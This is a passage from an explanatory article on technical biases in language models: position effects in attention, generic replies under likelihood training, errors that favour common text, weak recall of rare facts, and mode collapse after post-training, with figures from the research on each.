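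The pattern vanished when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". The causal mask and the position encodings had not changed, so they can't fully explain the pattern. The models seem to have learned to recognise a set of documents and to attend to its edges. Chowdhury's results also suggest that models learn to detect boundaries. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained network showed peaks of influence at the joins, but the untrained one did not.

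Yi and colleagues also gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher when the relevant documents received the most attention. This doesn't prove that attention caused the higher accuracy, because the researchers changed the order of the documents and not the attention itself.

### Reordering documents

The easiest remedy is to move the important text without changing the model. Yi and colleagues' method, AttnRank, uses about 400 sample prompts to measure how much attention a model gives to each position, then puts the most relevant document in the position that gets the most. It measures attention in the first layer because this worked better than using deeper layers. The table shows average accuracy across the ten models on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

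| Order of five documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| AttnRank | 44.72% | 34.72% |

AttnRank gained about two percentage points over a random order. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, putting the most relevant document last gained nearly as much, which suggests recency bias. Putting the best documents at both ends, as the U-shape would suggest, did slightly worse than a random order. The gains support the idea that uneven attention affects accuracy, but they don't show whether the mask, the encoding or the training data made it uneven.

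### Changing the attention, the encoding or the training

Correcting the attention scores tests the position encoding more directly. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) describes an experiment that reduced the positional part of the score in the heads that copy labels from examples in the prompt. In an early Llama model, the standard deviation of accuracy across orders of the examples fell from 0.30 to 0.18 on film reviews. It also fell on the other four datasets, and on all five in GPT-J, though sometimes by only 0.01. Position encoding therefore causes part of the recency bias in few-shot prompts, but much of the sensitivity to order remained after the correction.

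Chowdhury argues that changing RoPE treats only a symptom, since the untrained network had the same U-shape with and without it. But rotating random queries and keys makes no difference on average, so this result was expected. It doesn't show that RoPE is unimportant once a network has learned to use it.

Training a model on tasks that need information from every position addresses the position bias that comes from its data. Salvatore and colleagues' models recalled nearly all of a list when their only task was to repeat it, so a causal mask doesn't prevent a model from performing about equally well across positions. Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 fine-tuning method that reduced position bias in large models by training them on questions about information throughout long texts. They warn that such training is expensive and may weaken other abilities.

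Reasoning before answering nearly removed position effects in recent models. It probably helps in part because a model that first writes out the relevant passage puts a copy of it near the end of its context, where distance penalties and training on nearby text both favour it. Veseli and colleagues cite studies in which prompting models to state the relevant facts first improved their answers considerably.

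## Why likelihood training favours generic text

The chatbots of 2015 answered "I don't know" to almost any message. Researchers had borrowed their design from machine translation, so a network produced a reply as if it were translating the message. Galetzka and colleagues trace this idea to Ritter and colleagues, who pointed out a difficulty with it in 2011. A message has many more acceptable replies than a sentence has translations, because a reply doesn't have to mean the same thing as the message.

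### The most probable reply

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained an LSTM on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles. They used a beam search of width 200 to find probable replies and scored each one by its average log-probability per token. A score closer to zero means a more probable reply.

| Message | Top reply | Score | A more specific reply | Score |
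|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

A score of −0.91 corresponds to an average probability of 40% per token, and −1.55 to 21%. Because the scores are averaged over tokens, short length alone doesn't explain why "I don't know" ranks first. The network also produced sensible answers but ranked them lower. In tests on film dialogue, four stock sentences made up 32% of all replies, although only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

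Suppose people answer any message with the same stock reply 10% of the time. The other 90% is split evenly among 50 replies that suit the particular message, at 1.8% each. A network that learned these proportions perfectly would assign the stock reply more than five times the probability of any other. A decoder that picks the most probable reply would then produce the stock reply every time, rather than 10% of the time.

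The network in this example has learned the probabilities correctly. Its most probable output is untypical, like the all-heads run of the biased coin, and sampling from the network would produce the stock reply only 10% of the time. Each specific reply is less probable than the stock reply because there are so many specific replies to share the probability. "My name is", for example, can continue with thousands of names, and each name gets only a small share.

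Real training data probably made the problem worse. The subtitle files didn't record who was speaking, so some pairs joined lines from different conversations or scenes. In such a pair, the message gives no information about the reply, so the network's best prediction is a line that is common everywhere.

### Mutual information

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply that the message makes much more likely than usual. For a message S, their rule picks the reply T that maximises

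$$\log P(T\mid S)-\lambda\log P(T)$$

Here P(T) is the probability of the reply when no message is given, and λ sets how strongly the rule penalises common replies. With λ = 1, the expression is the mutual information between this message and this reply.

In the example, the stock reply has a probability of 0.10 after every message, so P(T) is also 0.10 and the ratio is 1. Suppose each specific reply has an overall probability of 0.0001. Its ratio is then 0.018/0.0001, or 180, so the rule picks a specific reply, as it does for any λ above about 0.25.

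The penalty on P(T) also applies to fluent sentences, because ordinary grammatical text is more probable than broken text. The rule therefore tended to choose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues tried two ways around this. One version penalised only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. The other took a list of candidates from the ordinary network and reranked it with a second network, which they had trained to predict the message from the reply. By Bayes' rule, the reranking is another form of the same objective:

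$$(1-\lambda)\log P(T\mid S)+\lambda\log P(S\mid T)$$

"I don't know" scores badly on the second term because it could have followed almost any message.

The table compares the methods on Twitter conversations and film dialogue. Variety is the number of different word pairs in the replies divided by the total number of words.

| Method | Twitter, BLEU | Twitter, variety | Films, BLEU | Films, variety |
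|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Penalty on common openings | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

Reranking helped less on film dialogue, where the candidate replies were already dull. Some of the new replies were clearly better. When asked "How come you never say it?", the ordinary network replied "I don't know", while the version with the penalty replied "Because I don't want to hurt you". But the same version's answers to "How old are you?" included the nonsensical "Long."

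Human judges preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the ordinary ones by a small but statistically significant margin. However, the test favoured the new method, because the researchers told the judges to prefer more specific replies. They had also chosen the test conversations partly for how interesting the replies were.

Greedy decoding also beat beam search on Twitter data, with a BLEU score of 4.51 and a variety score of 0.148, because it searches less thoroughly and often misses the most probable reply. Li and colleagues knew that sampling would increase variety too, but they wanted to find the right objective rather than add noise to a wrong one.

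### More varied, but no more informative

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, found that the mutual-information objective gives high scores to replies that merely repeat the message, because such replies make the message easy to predict. When someone said "You haven't seen my company car, have you?", the system with reranking answered "I haven't seen your company car, have you?"

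They measured this on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. Reranking raised the variety of word pairs from 6.3% to 9.3%, but the overlap between the reply and the previous message doubled from 15.6% to 31.5%. The penalty version also copied more, with an overlap of 26.7%, as we would expect, since both methods are forms of the same objective. Twenty graduate students then talked to each system and rated from 1 to 5 how specific and varied its replies were. The ordinary system scored 3.05, the penalty version 3.10 and the reranked version 3.02.

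Zhou and colleagues' alternative compares the reply's probability after the real conversation X with its probability after a scrambled version X′:

$$R=\log P(T\mid X)-\log P(T\mid X')$$

This resembles the mutual-information formula, but uses a scrambled conversation where that formula uses none. The main difference is that they used R as a reward during training, while Li and colleagues had applied their formula only when choosing a reply. The students gave the resulting system 3.34, a larger gain but still a small one for a method tested by its inventors.

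In adversarial training, a second network learns to tell human replies from generated ones, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second network classifies as human. If the chatbot uses stock replies more often than people do, they should help the second network identify generated text, so training should discourage them. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, however, a system trained this way was no more varied than the ordinary one, and the students rated it slightly lower, at 2.91.

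Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, argued that earlier work had confused lack of variety with lack of information. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is varied but uninformative. They therefore combined adversarial training, to make responses more varied, with a mutual-information term in the training objective, to make them more informative.

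On conversations from Reddit, the variety of word pairs was 0.153 for the ordinary system, 0.127 for reranking, 0.220 for the best combined system and 0.616 for people. Human judges saw much smaller differences between the systems. They found the combined system more informative than reranking in 51.6% of comparisons, and reranking more informative than the ordinary system in 51.0%. The combined system won only 38.5% of comparisons against human replies.

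Both sets of human ratings suggest that the variety scores overstated the progress. These scores count distinct words, so a system can raise them by copying the message or rewording an empty answer. The mutual-information objective is based on a correct explanation of why the most probable reply is dull, but a small network may generate few informative replies to choose from.

### When common text replaces the right answer

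A conversation allows many good replies, but some tasks have exactly one right answer. A common piece of text can still displace it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. If only one output fits, the first factor is zero for all the others and the second makes no difference. But a trained network rarely makes the first factor exactly zero, so the second can determine which candidate is most probable.

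One of their tests used rot-13, a simple cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. When GPT-4 decoded a message that should have ended in "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "a bridge of their own". The two words differ by one letter in the cipher, "bjy" and "bja". If, for example, the input fits "owl" 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position, then "own" is 50 times as probable overall.

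Li and colleagues' objective divides out this same factor, P(output). With λ = 1, their rule would compare only how well the candidates fit the input and would choose "owl". But "own" is usually the right reading, and the rule would lose the preference for common text that helps a model correct typing errors.

McCoy and colleagues compared ordinary news sentences with unlikely ones, which they made by replacing some words and then shuffling the order. A fixed rule determines the right answer in each task, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

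| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, ordinary sentences | Accuracy, unlikely sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In the last task, the unlikely sentences were also unlikely as inputs, which could account for part of the difference. The cipher test is better evidence that the output's probability matters, because its inputs were about equally improbable in both conditions. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in rot-13 instead, so that the input's probability varied, accuracy differed less, at 21% and 11%.

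In the most convincing test, McCoy and colleagues predicted which mistakes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would make. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "others" to "otters". Both models restored the original word more often than they gave the implausible one, which was the correct answer.

Bayes' rule also predicts that the worse a model is at a task, the more it should favour common text. With rot-10, a rarer cipher, some of GPT-4's answers had almost nothing to do with the input. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

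The same effect appears in counting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The paper attributes the difference to how often people write each number.

### Reasoning models

o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, showed the same effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the rot-13 test rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. So o1-preview decoded unlikely sentences almost as well as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary ones, but the gap between unlikely and ordinary sentences was no smaller. The model also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable.

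They suggest two reasons why reasoning might not remove the effect. A model produces its reasoning by predicting tokens, so each step may drift towards common text. The model may also select a line of reasoning because the resulting answer looks plausible.

More recent models do very well on simple tasks of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. On one of the five questions, GPT-5.4 got none of 100 answers right without reasoning and all 100 right with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting.

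That test didn't vary how common the right answer was, and differences in accuracy are hard to detect when a model is nearly perfect. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it needed far more reasoning tokens for the rarer task. When McCoy and colleagues made a different task harder by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at the less common reverse order. Reasoning may therefore have removed most of the errors on easy tasks but still required more tokens to reach the rarer answers.

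### Facts that training text rarely mentions

Common text also has an advantage during training, because the loss counts every occurrence. Suppose that learning a fact raises the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.9, which lowers the loss by 4.5 each time the fact appears. Learning a fact that appears 10,000 times then lowers the total loss by 45,000, while learning one that appears 10 times lowers it by 45. A network with limited capacity reduces its loss most by learning the common fact. If it hasn't learned where an obscure Italian poet was born, its best guess under this objective is a city where many Italian poets were born.

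In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly a model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, because only a third of 300 manually checked documents contained enough information to answer the question.

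Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly. This is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

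Accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times as many parameters as its largest version had.

### Stored but hard to recall

Model size still matters for obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, and accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model couldn't reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist had 10 to 50 citations. The results somewhat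 exaggerate the role of size, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

For better-known facts, the problem has shifted from storage to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning, these models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when asked directly.

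Recall failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the stored facts, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The recall test was stricter than the storage test, since it required correct answers to four differently worded questions. That may exaggerate how much these models fail to recall, but it applied equally to rare and popular facts, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

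Reasoning reduced the gap from 21 to 12.5 percentage points. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

When a model fails to recall a fact, it may substitute a more common one. *RPDR* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that models confuse rare facts with more popular ones, much as GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own". A model can avoid this error by looking the fact up, if the search succeeds. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most for rare facts and ended up higher than for common ones.

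## How later training narrows what a model writes

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that answers five separate requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" Sampling would have made the "I don't know" replies of early chatbots much rarer, but it helps far less here because post-training has moved most of the probability onto a few answers. Researchers call this concentration mode collapse, after the mode, or most probable output.

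### Similarity within and across models

To compare responses by meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For k responses from one model to the same request, with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_k$, the average similarity is

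$$\bar s=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Output diversity is then $1-\bar s$. Similarity across models is the same kind of average, but each pair contains responses from two different models.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They drew 50 responses per request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within one model's responses exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in descriptions of an iPhone case.

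For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared only pairs of the original responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Responses to the same request in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

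Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' claim that models' metaphors about time fall into two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In data from 43 of the original models, 90.2% of responses used the river and 3.3% used weaving. In 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of responses used the river. The two-group description was therefore poor, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated than it implied. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

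The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often does the same may be imitating them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines collapse relative to a target set of texts and reports that some models are more varied than their target.

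### Counting different answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes a small human comparison. The researchers gave 20 models 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and drew ten responses to each at temperature 1. They then used a classifier to group responses so similar that a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. The classifier's groupings matched human judgments on 79% of test pairs.

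The table shows the average number of groups among the ten responses. The usefulness score (maximum 10) adds up the quality of the responses, ignoring repeats and giving each response 20% less weight than the one before.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
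| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models gave more varied answers than large ones. Many of the smallest Llama model's answers were poor, but Gemma 2 2B's answers were both more varied and more useful than those of the larger Gemma model.

The researchers also wrote eight answers of their own to each of 100 prompts, and these were more varied than the answers of most models. They considered this a low estimate of human variety because they all worked or studied at the same institution. But they knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged them to be original.

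### Why a higher temperature is not enough

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used tasks where the right amount of variety is known. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time.

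Temperature could in principle restore the balance. If the scores of the top two answers differ by g, their odds at temperature T are

$$\frac{P_T(\text{first})}{P_T(\text{second})}=e^{g/T}$$

In some of the tests, g was above 14. At g = 14, the first answer is 1.2 million times as likely as the second at temperature 1, and still 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2, the highest OpenAI allowed. A 70/30 split between the two would require a temperature of about 17, which would turn ordinary text into nonsense.

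The model still had the information it needed. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities, or to list many draws in one response, its answers nearly matched the target distribution. The error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, averaged 0.03 for these answers and 0.52 for separate draws.

### Three training lines from one base model

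Kirk and colleagues had found in 2024 that training on human feedback reduces variety, both among responses to one request and between responses to different requests. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite that result and follow the loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of three training lines:

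- **Think** learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, then went through preference training (DPO) and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after its first stage and went through the same three kinds of training, but its examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

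The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. The table shows how the diversity of meaning changed at each training stage, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100%.

| Line | Training on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
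| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think had lost most of its variety before preference training, the stage often blamed for mode collapse. The broader examples in the Instruct line restored some of it, which suggests that using examples from only two models caused much of the loss. However, the lines also differ in other ways, and both ended with about the same variety. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it had changed less. It solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

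Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model's stories to 0.20 in Think's, even though Think's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning first pushes every response towards the same answer. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the Think models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell, especially on hard problems, but variety did not recover, except slightly on stories. The narrowing therefore lies in the model's weights, not in the format of its output.

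Some of the lost variety was only variety among wrong answers, since sixteen different mistakes also count as diverse. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity again among correct responses only and calculated how much of the drop remained. The share was 83% on instructions with strict format rules and 57% to 64% in mathematics. It was 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming tasks, where most of the loss therefore came from removing errors.

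Narrower output also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had at most 7 points left to gain.

### Larger models lose more

In *NoveltyBench*, the larger models gave less varied answers, but that comparison did not include base models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The entropy of these labels measures how much the stories differ.

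The variety of stories increased with model size for base models but decreased for tuned ones. Asking for several stories in one response increased variety, but tuned models still wrote less varied stories than base models.

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the narrow tuning data better. In their own training runs, models that predicted the tuning data more accurately wrote less varied stories, and adding more tuning examples reduced variety further. They also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when its training set covered fewer. Since the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that narrow training examples make a model's output narrower.

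Jang and colleagues' results also suggest that training on examples contributes to the narrowing. Mistral 7B was much worse at random draws after tuning, which reportedly used no human feedback, than its base model was. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. By contrast, further pretraining on code did not make Qwen2.5 worse at the task.

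### How small differences in reward grow

Preference training and reinforcement learning add a different pressure, because they favour responses that earn a higher reward. If reward were all that mattered, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

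$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For two answers, A and B, training therefore multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. With β = 0.1, A ends up at 73%. With β = 0.02, it ends up at 99.3%. If the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, so an answer that started out 99 times as likely as the other stays 99 times as likely, however long training continues.

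GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the problem often lies in the training goal itself. With a weak penalty or equal rewards, the best solution tends to be concentrated, so even a perfect training procedure would produce a narrow model. They show that the best solution also tends to be concentrated when π and $\pi_0$ are swapped in the penalty, a change many researchers expected to preserve more variety.

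### Raters prefer familiar text

The reward often comes from human ratings, and people tend to like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a set of rated responses, using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the response that was more probable under a base model. A one-unit increase in average log-probability per token was associated with an increase of 0.57 or 0.65 in the helpfulness score, depending on the base model.

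If u(y) is the real quality of a response and α is the strength of the bias, the reward becomes $r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$. Putting this into the formula for the best solution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{u(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The bias has the same effect among equally good responses as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model tells one joke 10% of the time and 90 equally good ones 1% of the time each. The first joke's share rises to 53% with γ = 2 and to 92% with γ = 3.

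It remains unclear how large γ is in practice. The measured values of α can't simply be inserted into the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. A more probable response may also be clearer, and raters could reasonably reward that even when both responses are equally correct. Typicality bias also can't explain the loss in Olmo 3's Think line, because most of that loss came before any preference training.

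### Popular answers get more practice

A model can also favour one of several equally good answers because of how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified model that chooses directly among a few possible answers, with no penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer i and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then during training

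$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose A and B are both correct and receive a reward of 1. The model produces A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the remaining 40% of its answers are wrong and receive 0. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B each have an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is positive, so A's lead over B grows. B is just as good, but A gets more reinforcement because the model produces it more often.

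Sinha and colleagues' equation does not fully support their claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantage of the correct ones shrinks towards zero and A's lead grows more slowly. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, the equation would predict no change.

### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." If the model always gave its most probable output, repeated requests for one joke would return the same joke, while a request for five would return five different ones. The table gives the diversity of meaning, $1-\bar s$, averaged over several models.

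| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five responses | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8% | 38.2% | 62.9% |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. Human raters agreed, scoring the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single responses, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, their scores were almost the same for single responses (2.74) and plain lists (2.76), but higher for lists with probabilities (3.06).

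*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they had tried was removing the reasoning. However, the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and very long lists made the responses worse. The model also has to generate four extra jokes for a user who needs only one.

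Rewording the prompt has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The embeddings of the responses became more varied, and among responses that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

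### Changing the training

Springer and colleagues' remedy separates choosing a subject from writing about it. They pretrain their models on passages preceded by short labels, such as the passage's topic, location and characters. Instruction tuning then trains the model to write responses that fit given labels, but the labels do not count towards the loss, so tuning does not directly train how the model chooses a subject. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates labels, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match.

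In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between ordinary instruction tuning and the base model. Average scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests were almost unchanged, at 62.3% and 62.4%. But another model has to label the pretraining text, and adding labels only during tuning achieved much less. Springer and colleagues haven't tested the method on models above 2.5 billion parameters, where the loss of variety is greatest.

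Other methods change the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs in the current group of samples. If two correct answers make up 50% and 10% of a group, their rewards of 1 become 2 and 10, which cancels the advantage of being popular. In theory, training then settles on

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so equally good answers become equally likely. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training ended up in one region, while the corrected version found all four. The formula also implies a cost, since an answer half as good as the best one still appears half as often. And the program must recognise when two responses are the same answer, which is easy for a number and hard for a story. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different change to the objective, called MARA, which makes a distribution with several good answers the goal of training.

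### Defaults and steerability

Post-training is partly meant to narrow what a model writes, since it should make bad responses rare. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models wrote much less varied stories than the base model, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Someone who asks for a single story may well be better off with the less varied model. The loss of variety matters more when many people use the same model for ideas, or when a question has several defensible answers. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's.

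A narrow default does little harm if users can easily change it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. They call a model's ability to adopt a requested perspective "steerability" and test whether training can damage it.

In one study, researchers used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions. The models soon chose the trained side almost every time by default. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. This decline also appeared when the models answered in their own words,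 but later in training.

In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. Less often, it could identify the matching answer but still gave the other one. Further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost steerability and mostly preserved the default. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much steerability commercial assistants have lost.

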